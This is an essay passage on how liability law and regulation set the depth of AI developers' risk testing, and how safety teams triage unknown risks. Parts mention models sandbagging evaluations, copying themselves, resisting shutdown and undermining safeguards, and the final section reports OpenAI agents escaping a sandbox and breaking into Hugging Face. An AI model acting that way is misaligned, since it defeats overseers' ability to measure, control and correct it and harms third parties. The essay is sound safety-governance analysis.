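The burden, B, is also open to dispute. Three weeks of testing may cost a developer little in salaries but a great deal in lost sales, so the result can depend on whether B includes lost revenue.

Economists who use the formula count costs to everybody, so they include the benefits users miss while they wait but exclude sales lost to a competitor. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan considers the weight negligence gives to such benefits one of its main advantages over strict liability. Suppose a model would bring $500 million in benefits, of which its developer would collect only $100 million, and would do $200 million of harm even after every reasonable precaution. A developer that owed only reasonable care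 would release the model, but a strictly liable developer would not, even though people on the whole would gain from it.

The same feature lets developers exaggerate the burden, B. Almost any delay to a general-purpose model postpones something useful to somebody, so an optimistic developer can claim a high B unless the court demands evidence.

Negligence also fits badly with the duty to investigate a system or hold it back. Courts decide whether a company carried out an activity with enough care, but rarely whether it should have done less of the activity. To decide that, they would have to compare what customers gain from a product with everything it costs, which is a job for a market or a planning ministry. A developer that ran every affordable test may therefore escape liability even if its tests left so much doubt that it should have held the system back.

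Large losses raise a different problem. In theory, the larger L is, the more the developer has to spend. But the verdict comes only after the harm, and a company that can pay only part of the loss has too little reason to test, like the developer that bore just part of the $400 million. Kierans and colleagues compare this with nuclear power, where a 1957 American law caps what the industry must pay for an accident at the insurance available to it. The cap helps victims get some money quickly, but it does not limit the damage from a meltdown.

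In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the chance that a company will never face a lawsuit weakens its incentives in the same way. Regulators, however, know less about the risk than the company does. Shavell concludes that using liability and regulation together generally works better than relying on either alone. This implies that the threat of a lawsuit can be enough to make developers test for ordinary failures, such as bad medical advice, but tests for the worst harms need some other support. Some regulators require more than the Hand formula does, excusing a company from a precaution only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk.

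### Judging after the accident

The formula requires the probability of an accident as it stood beforehand, but a jury sees the case afterwards. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave people evidence about whether a town should have taken precautions against a flood. About three quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. Most of those told that a flood had happened found the town negligent for not taking the precautions. An attempt to correct this hindsight bias made no significant difference.

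Hindsight bias probably affects judgments about duties to investigate more than judgments about other duties, though the experiment did not examine them, because the prompt that exposes a flaw looks obvious once everyone knows it. A jury with this bias in effect applies the rule under which the glue company pays for any danger that was there, known or not. That rule can push companies into wasteful testing, and it removes the defence that a careful search should provide.

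A record made before the accident is the best protection. Kierans and colleagues recommend that developers document their decisions about risks and the reasons for them. A jury could then read how likely the developer thought each harm was at the time. The record would also reveal if the developer had never estimated those chances. Kierans and colleagues cite a study that attributes the Fukushima nuclear disaster partly to officials' "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formal safety procedures continued.

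### Adapting negligence to AI

Scholars of AI liability disagree about how far courts should change the ordinary rules. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for liability because it is general enough for models that do many kinds of work, but he proposes two changes. The first would extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. The second would adopt a "malfunction doctrine" like the one in product law. Under this doctrine, a victim could put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect.

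The malfunction doctrine would ease the problem of proving what a missing test would have found. A victim whose money an AI agent had stolen would need to show the theft, and the developer would have a strong motive to explain what it had done to prevent it, which it could do if it had good records of its testing. The doctrine helps less when a person uses the model to cause harm, because a model that helpfully answers a criminal's question has not obviously malfunctioned.

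Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, deals with an earlier question in a lawsuit, whether the developer owed a duty at all. A negligence claim normally fails if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the injury, and Abungu expects developers to argue that an AI agent's particular mistake was too strange to foresee. In one of his examples, an agent running a hospital's schedule moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. He replies to this argument that developers make their systems hard to predict through "abstraction choices", which favor performance over designs that people can interpret. He thinks it unfair for a company to escape liability by pointing to unpredictability it engineered. He therefore argues that courts, when deciding whether a duty existed, should treat it as foreseeable that autonomous agents may physically injure people through malfunction,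 misuse or misalignment (pursuing aims their makers did not intend).

Abungu's argument resembles the case against Adams, who stayed at home until he could no longer keep his lunch appointment. It shows that developers chose systems they could not fully predict, but not that the choice was unreasonable, since a more transparent system might have been far less useful. His proposal also leaves the problem of P unsolved. A developer can easily foresee that some agent will injure someone, but that does not help it choose which of 10,000 possible tests to run. Abungu wants courts to keep examining the facts of each case when they decide whether the developer was careless, and they would need the Hand formula at that stage.

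### Liability as a reason not to look

Ramakrishnan's most troubling conclusion is that the threat of lawsuits is likely to discourage developers from investigating new risks and disclosing what they find, because the findings, like incident reports, could become evidence against them. Society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models might do, so Ramakrishnan calls liability on its own inadequate and in some respects perverse.

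Insurance can make the problem worse. Bajtelsmit and Thistle consider companies that dislike risk and can buy liability insurance. A company can insure against being one of the dangerous ones only if it buys the insurance before finding out whether it is. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that a company may be better off without this information even when it is free, under both strict liability and negligence.

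Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite research on the nuclear industry, based partly on work with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thorough records of how a company manages its risks can significantly reduce its exposure to lawsuits and make insurance easier to get. The two views are compatible because they apply to different test results. A record helps a developer that looked and found nothing, or found a flaw and fixed it, but it does great damage to one that found a flaw and released the model anyway. Most results are less clear. An evaluation may show that a model sometimes gives a would-be poisoner useful hints, and the developer may add a filter that catches most of them. A developer that expects results like these can't tell in advance whether its records will help or hurt it in court, and its lawyers may well advise it not to look.

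A firm duty to test removes part of the temptation to avoid testing, since ignorance no longer protects a developer from liability. But courts can enforce the duty only after an injury, against a company that can pay, and on behalf of a victim who can prove what the test would have shown. Ramakrishnan concludes that no change to the liability rules will be enough, and that government bodies or credibly neutral experts need the power to ensure that developers investigate properly before anyone is hurt.

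## How regulation sets the required depth of inquiry

Courts that apply negligence rules decide after an accident how thoroughly a company should have investigated risks. Regulators can decide this beforehand, and in several industries they did so long before AI risk became a concern. Such a rule must specify what triggers the duty to investigate, how much cost excuses a company from investigating further, and what happens when the information would cost too much. Rules differ most on the last point, which also matters most to a developer that says it could not afford a test.

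### The mine road

In 1949 the English Court of Appeal heard *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a miner, Mr Edwards, who was killed when a section of underground roadway collapsed on him. The Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, according to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a case summary from a British legal charity, the law gave mine owners an absolute duty to make such roads secure. An owner could escape liability only by proving that securing the road was not "reasonably practicable".

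The court found for Edwards's widow. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice in "money, time or trouble". The owner avoids liability only if the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

This rule is stricter than the Hand formula, which does not require any precaution that costs more than it saves. It also reverses the burden of proof. An American victim usually has to show that the missing precaution was worth its cost, while the mine owner had to show that its cost far outweighed its benefit. An owner who has never inspected the roof will find it hard to prove that the risk was insignificant, so a rule about precautions also gives him a reason to inspect.

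The same test now governs most British workplace safety. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, explains how to apply it in its guidance for inspectors. Companies must assess their risks, with more rigour where the risk is greater. They need only consider hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm, because a duty to address every hazard would be "excessive and largely useless". A foreseeable but unlikely event, such as an earthquake, may still count if the consequences would be bad enough. In 1993 the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in the main safety statute means the possibility of danger, so a business can break the law without putting anyone in actual danger.

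HSE's inspectors may not take account of a company's size or finances, since that would give poorer firms an advantage over their competitors. They do count the cost of stopping work, but they expect companies to fit safety measures into planned shutdowns where they can. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* counts postponed production only as the interest lost, plus some running costs. An AI developer under these rules could not count three weeks of delayed sales as lost if most customers would buy later.

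### The $400 million flaw under a stricter test

No formula determines when a safety measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, but regulators have rules of thumb. HSE reports that its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to three for risks to workers, meaning that a company may have to adopt a measure that costs up to three times the value of the harm it prevents. For risks to the public, they use a factor of two when the risk is low and ten when it is high.

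These factors change the result for the model with a possible $400 million flaw. The fix cost $30 million, and a $3 million test caught 80 percent of flaws but raised false alarms on 10 percent of sound models. If the chance of a flaw is *p*, testing and then fixing every flagged model costs 6 + 21*p* on average, in millions of dollars, and prevents 320*p* of harm. With a disproportion factor of *k*, the developer must do this when 6 + 21*p* ≤ 320*kp*, and must fix the model without testing when 30 ≤ 400*kp*.

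| Factor | Testing becomes compulsory when the chance of a flaw reaches | Fixing without a test passes the cost test at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (costs and benefits weigh equally) | 2.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 0.64% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.19% | 0.75% |

A stricter factor makes the test compulsory for much less likely flaws. It also makes agreement easier among experts who put the chance of a flaw at either 0.1 or 10 percent. For the test to be worth buying, the chance that the pessimists are right had to be at least 19 percent. Now it has to be only about 5 percent with a factor of three and 1 percent with a factor of ten.

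A stricter factor can make testing pointless. At the original 5 percent, the fix costs 1.5 times the $20 million of harm it prevents, which is well within a factor of three. HSE compares each option with the present situation and expects the company to choose the safest one whose cost is within the factor, even if a slightly less safe option is much cheaper. The developer would therefore have to fix every model regardless of the test result.

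The options can also be compared with each other. Fixing every model costs about $23 million more than testing first and fixing only the flagged ones, but prevents only $4 million more harm. The extra cost is 5.7 times the extra harm prevented, so a factor of three would let the developer test first but a factor of ten would not. If no fix exists, holding the model back replaces fixing it in the calculation, and the benefits lost to the delay count as the cost.

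Some regulators require safety measures that cost substantially more than they are worth, and many economists dislike this. *ALARP*, a paper named after the British standard of reducing risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", describes how such requirements conflict with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which recommends a measure only if it costs no more than it is worth. The money might prevent more harm if it were spent elsewhere.

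HSE defends its bias toward safety as a way to compensate for imprecise estimates. According to its checklist, some figures may be wrong by a factor of three or more. If a company can reject a safety measure only when the cost is more than three times the benefit, an estimate of four times is not a compelling case, because a threefold error could put the true ratio below three. This defence suits AI, where estimates are poor, but only up to a point. If nobody knows whether a flaw has a chance of one in a hundred or one in a million, multiplying the benefit by ten does not settle whether to test for it.

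### When the information costs too much

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law in 1970, requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, but it doesn't require them to choose the least harmful option. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued binding rules for these studies, including one on missing information.

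The Federal Register (1986) reprints the original wording. If the missing information was essential to a reasoned choice and the overall cost of getting it was not "exorbitant", the agency had to get it. If the cost was exorbitant, or nobody knew how to get the information, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it went ahead, it had to publish a worst-case analysis with some indication of how probable the worst case was.

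Agencies and businesses complained about the worst-case requirement for years. In 1983 the Council proposed a minimum probability below which the rule would not apply, then withdrew the idea. In 1986 it abolished the requirement, arguing that worst-case analysis "can breed endless hypothesis and speculation". One commenter suspected that agencies resisted the requirement because they didn't want to admit the harm their favoured projects might do. The Council replied that such analyses were possible but that the technique was flawed.

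Under the 1986 version, an agency that could not get the information had to say so and explain why the information mattered. It then had to summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the likely effects using generally accepted methods. The requirement covered improbable catastrophes, provided the analysis rested on credible evidence and not on "pure conjecture". For AI, such a rule would require developers to discuss a risk supported by experiments or accepted theory, but not a purely speculative harm.

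The Council had also considered replacing "exorbitant" with a duty to make reasonable efforts. Commenters objected that the bar was deliberately high, to counter agencies' reluctance to seek information, and the Council kept it. The same wording appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012). The Council wanted agencies to judge the cost of information, including delay and staff time, in light of their "overall program needs", not against the severity of the harm. An agency with a small programme might therefore find a study's cost exorbitant when a larger one would pay for it, whereas HSE considers the size of the risk regardless of the budget.

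Most of this is no longer in force. The Council on Environmental Quality had drawn its authority from an executive order that President Carter signed in 1977, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) withdrew all the regulations from 11 April. Its 2026 document of the same title made the withdrawal final that January, after about 108,000 public submissions, some 90,000 of them form letters. The Council reasoned that without the order it had no power to bind other agencies.

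The statute is still in force, with a weaker provision that Congress added in 2023, reproduced in FindLaw's *Procedure for determination of level of review*. When an agency decides what level of review a project needs, it doesn't have to do new research unless the research is essential to a reasoned choice and the cost and time are "not unreasonable". The Council had already changed "exorbitant" to "unreasonable" in a 2020 revision of its own rules.

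Each agency now writes its own procedures. The Council on Environmental Quality's nonbinding *Agency NEPA Procedures Template* applies the weaker cost test to the whole study. An agency that can't get information at a reasonable cost only has to "make clear" that the information is lacking. Under the template, agencies also have two years for a full study and are expected to publish whatever they have on the day the deadline expires, unless the analysis would be inadequate. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*, the agencies' new procedures mostly follow the template. The Department of the Interior has moved most of its procedures into an internal handbook.

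Over five decades, regulation has gone from requiring a published worst case when information is missing to requiring only an admission that it is missing. An AI developer could meet the current standard by stating in its release notes that it had not examined a certain risk. This would help outside researchers decide where to look, but it would give the developer almost no reason to examine the risk.

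### No data, no market

Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with data on its hazards, and may not sell it without that data. The amount of data required rises with tonnage. At one tonne, the company needs basic tests, such as whether the substance causes mutations in bacteria. At 10 tonnes, it generally needs a 28-day repeated-dose study in animals and a report on safe use. At 100 tonnes, it needs a 90-day study and tests for harm to unborn offspring, and at 1,000 tonnes it may need further reproductive and cancer studies.

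Under REACH, a company may omit a test if existing evidence already answers the question, if the test is technically impossible, or, for some tests, if it can show that people and the environment will have no significant exposure. It may not omit a test merely because it lacks the money. REACH also reduces the burden by making companies that register the same substance share animal test data and split the cost. The same arrangement would help the five developers who could all use the result of one $20 million test.

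Tonnage roughly indicates how many people a substance might reach, but not how poisonous it is. A company can make 900 kilograms of a potent poison a year without registering it, although other laws may apply, while 1,000 tonnes of something fairly harmless requires the full set of data. REACH partly corrects for this by making some results trigger further work. If the bacterial test finds mutations, for example, the company has to consider more tests immediately. This resembles the two-step rule for AI, in which a cheap check comes before any expensive test.

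REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, requires more data on a chemical as its tonnage rises. The nearest equivalent of tonnage for an AI model is its number of users. A similar rule could let a developer serve a few thousand users after basic tests and require more data before it served a million. But the worst misuse may need only one user, and a developer can't be sure before release how many users a model will have.

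### What a board has to know

Company law instead regulates whether directors ask about risk at all. Many large American companies, including Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet, are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts developed a duty to do so in *Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million after investigations into payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and its shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. The judge held that directors must try in good faith to ensure that a reporting system exists to alert them to such problems. But he thought only a sustained or systematic failure would make them liable, and he left the details of the system to their business judgment.

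Shareholders rarely won such claims in the two decades before *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject, and that managers had received reports of contamination that never reached the directors. Blue Bell pointed out that it had followed food regulations and had inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because factory inspections did not amount to monitoring by the board. The court reasoned that food safety is critical to the whole business of a company that makes only ice cream.

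A Delaware court would probably view the safety of a company's main AI model in the same way. The duty is useful because it costs little to meet. A board with no money for another evaluation can still ask which risks the staff have not examined, and the minutes would make the answer hard to disown later. But a board that hears about the testing budget every quarter and leaves it far too small has very likely met the duty. A claim for breach belongs to the company, so any damages compensate the company for its losses, not the people the product hurt.

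### The European code for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

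That chapter requires every signatory to assess four named risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. Each signatory must also list other possible systemic risks, using research, incidents and what it knows of similar models, and decide which of them its model poses. Its evaluations must include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. The code thus imposes a limited duty to search for unknown risks, a duty that the British test of foreseeable hazards barely imposes.

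The code is unusually specific about resources. Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question, for example through a relevant doctorate or several years' experience in the field. They must also have engineering support, suitable access to the model, enough compute for long runs and repeated attempts, and enough time, which for most risks could be 20 business days. SecureBio had four with Astra, though the 20 days are an example and not a strict minimum, and OpenAI's own teams may have had longer.

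The code sets no explicit limit on cost, but it requires scrutiny in proportion to the risk. Missing information counts against the model. Before going ahead, a signatory must decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for what its tests may have missed. If it searches early for qualified outside evaluators and finds none, it may proceed without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty. This comes close to requiring developers to investigate a model or hold it back, since each missing test makes the release harder to justify. But the developer sets the margin itself, subject to review by the European Commission's AI Office, so an optimistic developer has some leeway.

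Firms with up to a few hundred staff may ask the AI Office for support, and the code allows them simpler ways of complying, such as exemptions from some reporting, but they still have to assess the risks. This division is sensible because a small company's model may be as dangerous as a large company's, and expert help from a public body reduces the company's costs without reducing the protection.

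A signatory also needs no outside evaluators for a given risk if its model is at least as safe on that risk as one that has already passed a full assessment. To qualify, the signatory must have found no materially different way for the harm to occur, the new model must score no higher on simple tests of the relevant abilities, and there must be no known difference that could foreseeably increase the risk. This exemption saves effort on minor updates, but its reliance on simple tests is a weakness. When researchers made models sound warmer, the models made more errors, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed. A developer that didn't foresee the effect of such a change could conclude in good faith that it made no relevant difference.

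### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, including how they define thresholds for dangerous abilities and use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

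The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, through routes such as weapons, autonomous crime or escape from its developer's control. The flaw in the earlier example, with $400 million in damage, would fall outside the law unless it also killed or seriously injured more than 50 people.

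The law sets no minimum number of tests, staff or days. A company that finds its own framework too expensive can rewrite it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, but it can't promise an evaluation and quietly skip it. The penalty for doing so is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold at which the law applies and a third of the price of the $3 million test. The company would probably suffer more from the embarrassment and from the help that a proven broken promise would give a plaintiff.

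New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have let the state challenge a release on the ground that the developer had learned too little about the model to make the risk reasonable. Amendments negotiated with the governor removed the ban and brought the text close to California's law, under which developers publish frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. In both states, the main check on a thin assessment is now that outsiders can read about it. New York developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law.

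### Size, expected harm and fixed minimums

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains an enormous model on customer-service calls, while a firm of 30 people trains a modest model to design viruses. California's thresholds would impose the full set of duties on the large company and might not cover the small firm at all. Rules that scale with size are simple to apply, because revenue and compute are fairly easy to measure, and they spare firms that couldn't handle the paperwork. But size is at best a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to get the same abilities from less compute.

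Rules that scale with expected harm would treat the two companies correctly if regulators could estimate the harm. HSE's inspectors often can, because there is a long record of scaffolding falls. For a new kind of model, regulators would face the same circularity as courts using the Hand formula, and the developer that has investigated least will have the least evidence of danger. The British approach reduces this problem by making the company prove its case, and AI law could do the same. A developer would then have to show that a test it omitted would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk, and not knowing how likely the flaw is would count against it.

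A fixed minimum avoids the need for an estimate. Every developer above the threshold tests for the same four dangers, and none can skip a test by calling the danger improbable. The drawbacks are that some effort is wasted on models that plainly lack the relevant ability, and that companies may treat the minimum as all they need to do. Legislators also have to keep the list current, since one from 2019 would probably not have included AI agents that break out of their test environments.

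The most workable arrangement combines the last two kinds of rule. Developers would have to briefly assess every capable model, and the findings would determine how much further they must investigate, as in the more cautious parts of REACH. A firm's size would then affect only how much help it gets paying for the work. But even a modest minimum can use up a small developer's capacity. A team that spends 20 business days on each of the EU code's four named risks would need 16 weeks to get through them before looking at any other risk.

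## Choosing which unknown risks to examine first

A developer that has met every fixed minimum will still have other risks to examine and too little money to examine them all. Deciding which to examine first is triage, a term from emergency medicine. A triage nurse spends a minute or two with each arriving patient and sends the most urgent cases to a doctor first, because someone might die waiting if the doctor fully examined everyone in order of arrival.

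A safety team can do much the same in four steps:

1. List the harms the model might cause, using threat models, past incidents and published research.
2. Screen every harm on the list with a cheap test.
3. Test in depth the harms that the screen flags.
4. Keep some money for open-ended searching, since some harms will be on no list.

### Twenty risks and $10 million

Suppose a team has $10 million and a list of 20 possible harms. Two of them are real, but the team doesn't know which. Fully testing one costs $2 million and always gives the right answer. If the team fully tests five at random, it finds 0.5 real harms on average and has a 55 percent chance of finding neither.

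Now suppose a quick screen costs $100,000 per risk, catches 80 percent of real risks and raises false alarms on 10 percent of the others. Screening all 20 costs $2 million. On average the screen flags 1.6 of the two real risks and 1.8 of the 18 harmless ones, or 3.4 in total. Full tests of those 3.4 cost $6.8 million and confirm the 1.6 real ones. The team finds three times as many real risks and spends $8.8 million instead of $10 million.

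The number of flags varies, though, and the $8 million left after screening pays for only four full tests. About one time in five, the screen flags more than four risks. If the team then picks four of them at random, its average falls to about 1.5.

The screen raises a flagged risk's chance of being real from 10 percent to 47 percent and lowers an unflagged risk's chance to 2.4 percent. Even a screen that caught only 30 percent of real risks would lead the team to nearly 0.6 real risks on average, slightly better than picking at random.

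A clean screen doesn't always justify dropping a risk. If researchers keep testing until the next test is worth less than it costs, a 2.4 percent chance of a harm above about $83 million justifies a $2 million test, provided a cheap fix would prevent the harm. A harm that could kill thousands of people should therefore get a full test whatever the screen's result.

The example also assumes that the screen's misses are independent, but in practice one blind spot may hide several risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses "sandbagging" to mean that a model performs differently in tests than it would under real conditions. If both real risks came from a model that hid its abilities, the cheap screens would probably catch neither. OpenAI's answer is to find a test that overcomes the sandbagging, or else to assume a cautiously high score. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*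 (2026) shows that Google also looks for deliberate underperformance when it assesses weapons risks.

### What to rank the risks by

The 20 harms in the example were all equally bad. Real ones differ, and a team can rank them by five criteria:

- Severity is how many people the harm would affect and how badly.
- Plausibility is whether anyone can describe the steps by which the model would cause the harm, and how likely those steps are.
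- Irreversibility is whether anyone could repair the damage afterwards. A company can reset leaked passwords, but nobody can recall a virus.
- Measurability is whether a test exists whose results track the danger.
- Neglect is how little other people are doing about the risk. The first $2 million that anyone spends on a question usually teaches more than the fiftieth.

The more severe of two risks is often harder to test for. Suppose a team has $2 million for one of two tests, and each risk has a 10 percent chance of being real. One risk is that the model recommends dangerous doses of medicine, which would do $100 million of harm, and the test for it would catch the problem 90 percent of the time. The other is that the model secretly plants flaws in the software it writes, which would do $10 billion of harm, but the test would catch the problem only 5 percent of the time. If the team can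 cheaply fix whatever it finds, the medical test prevents $9 million of harm on average and the software test prevents $50 million, so the software test is the better buy.

If the software test caught only 0.5 percent of cases, it would prevent $5 million of harm, and the medical test would be the better choice. But without many known cases to try them on, nobody can easily distinguish a test that catches 5 percent of cases from one that catches 0.5 percent. The team might do better to spend the money on developing a better test. If $2 million of research had a one-in-five chance of raising the catch rate from 0.5 to 50 percent, its expected benefit would be almost $100 million.

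Under Principle 24 of the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company that can't address all its harmful effects on people at once should start with the most severe ones and those that a delay would make impossible to remedy. A harm is more severe the graver it is, the more people it affects and the harder it is to put right. The Human Rights Council endorsed the principles in 2011, but they are not binding law.

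This rule leaves out how likely the harm is. That makes sense for a clothing company that already knows its suppliers' factories are unsafe. But a team that applied the rule literally to unknown risks would spend its whole budget on the worst harm anyone could imagine. Severity should decide the order only among risks that have passed a plausibility check, which the cheap screen can provide.

### The lists developers use

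OpenAI tracks a risk most closely only if it meets five conditions. There must be an identifiable path from the model's abilities to the harm. OpenAI must be able to build or adopt a test that closely tracks the danger. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must be new, meaning people could not have caused it with the tools of about 2021. And it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

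A risk must meet every one of these conditions, so a strong score on one can't make up for a weak score on another. A slow harm that people could still correct fails, no matter how many people it affects. Neglect is not one of the conditions, though a risk that nobody else is studying could meet them all.

Three risks met OpenAI's criteria in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. OpenAI keeps a second list for risks that might become severe but don't yet qualify, including sandbagging, models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, and models that undermine their own safeguards. It promises to work out how these risks could cause harm and to develop better tests for them. Nuclear weapons moved to this second list in 2025, partly because the relevant expertise is secret and OpenAI could not fully study the danger outside a classified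 setting. OpenAI would surely have kept them on the first list if it had considered only severity.

OpenAI runs its tests in the same order as the four-step procedure. Every model the framework covers first goes through automated evaluations, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have become dangerous. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, then reviews the results and can ask for "deep dives" such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. OpenAI says it now releases models more often and needs tests that keep up. If the automated scores stay low, though, the group may decide that no further testing is necessary, so the procedure depends heavily on the automated tests missing few real dangers.

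The lists change, and developers disagree about them. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025 because persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm, and said it would handle the problem through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision as a whole split safety experts, some of whom praised its clearer categories. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a category for models so persuasive that they could change users' beliefs, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Harmful manipulation has since reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate May 2026 document on how the company complies with Californian and European rules.

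Persuasion would have stayed on the list of risks to examine under the United Nations rule, which compares a company's harms with one another and has no absolute bar. OpenAI's bar keeps the budget for catastrophes from being spent on many lesser problems, but a risk that falls below it will be studied only if another team has the money and time.

### When testing starts again

A ranking goes out of date as models improve, so developers also need a rule for repeating the work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers and finds that nine specify how often to run evaluations.

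Some early policies relied on effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with gains in the efficiency of the methods. If a developer triples its computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. Anthropic's first policy called for new assessments after a fourfold increase or after three months of improvements made since the main training run. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. According to the change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month schedule had pushed teams into frequent evaluations that held back more thorough testing and better methods.

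How often to repeat tests is also a triage decision. If a full round takes two months, testing every three months uses eight months of the year, and testing every six months uses four. The less frequent schedule frees four months for building better tests, but a dangerous new ability may go unnoticed for three months longer.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, set a target of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now ties testing to releases and to changes in what a model can do. Anthropic has also dropped its compute trigger.

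| Developer | Main risks on the list | What now prompts a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | A new frontier model, a much more capable agent, or a significant change in how people can use an existing model |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | A public risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis of any model that is significantly more capable or, if used only internally, significantly riskier |
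| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | The first external release, then any later version whose new abilities could undermine the earlier finding that the risk was acceptable |

The new triggers fit the danger better than the old ones, but they require more judgement than checking a date or the amount of computing used. Google DeepMind has to judge whether a model's abilities have materially changed before deciding whether it needs a full assessment. It makes that judgement at the end of a round of later-stage training, using general benchmarks, the model's size and origin, and sometimes light versions of the company's danger tests. This process could miss a change that barely affects benchmark scores, like the one that made friendly-sounding models less accurate. Anthropic's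 report is a useful backstop because it is due every three to six months, whether or not anyone has noticed a change. It must also include Anthropic's criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, so outsiders can criticise the choice.

### How triage goes wrong

Teams drift towards risks that are easy to measure, because a test with a clear score gives a manager something to report, while a month spent on a vague danger may produce only a memo. Anthropic is open about making such a choice. Its threshold for automated research covers fields where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because that field is "more tractable to assess". This is reasonable, since faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers, but it would be harder to defend if Anthropic never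 evaluated weapons research. A developer can guard against such neglect by recording whether it ranked each risk low because the danger was small or because the test was poor, since a poor test is a reason to fund a better one.

Companies may also be tempted to copy one another's lists. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its five conditions, and the lists of the three developers in the table overlap heavily. Some copying is sensible, because the common items are there for good reasons and each company still has to test its own model. But twelve similar lists shouldn't be counted as twelve independent opinions. If the first company overlooked a danger, the others will probably overlook it too, and people will begin to mistake its absence for agreement that it doesn't matter. Google DeepMind added manipulation just after OpenAI dropped persuasion, and this disagreement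 was better for the field than agreement would have been, whichever company was right.

The hardest mistake to spot is dropping a risk for lack of evidence when nobody has looked for any. An unstudied danger can easily fail OpenAI's conditions on plausibility and measurability because nobody has traced how it would cause harm or built a test for it. The second list reduces this problem for dangers that already have a name. In the example of 20 risks, an unscreened risk still has a 10 percent chance of being real, about four times the 2.4 percent chance for one that the screen cleared, and this difference is lost if both are recorded as "no evidence of harm".

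### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident is a good test of how to choose which risks to examine first, because OpenAI had published its list of priority risks more than a year earlier.

OpenAI had already listed the general danger. In the cybersecurity entry of its 2025 framework, it warned that models able to get past its technical safeguards, "such as sandboxing or monitoring services", could compromise its ability to track and reduce all the other risks. It expected this to happen in combination with the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction, which was on the second list. Its legal compliance document, from two months before the break-in, also listed loss of control.

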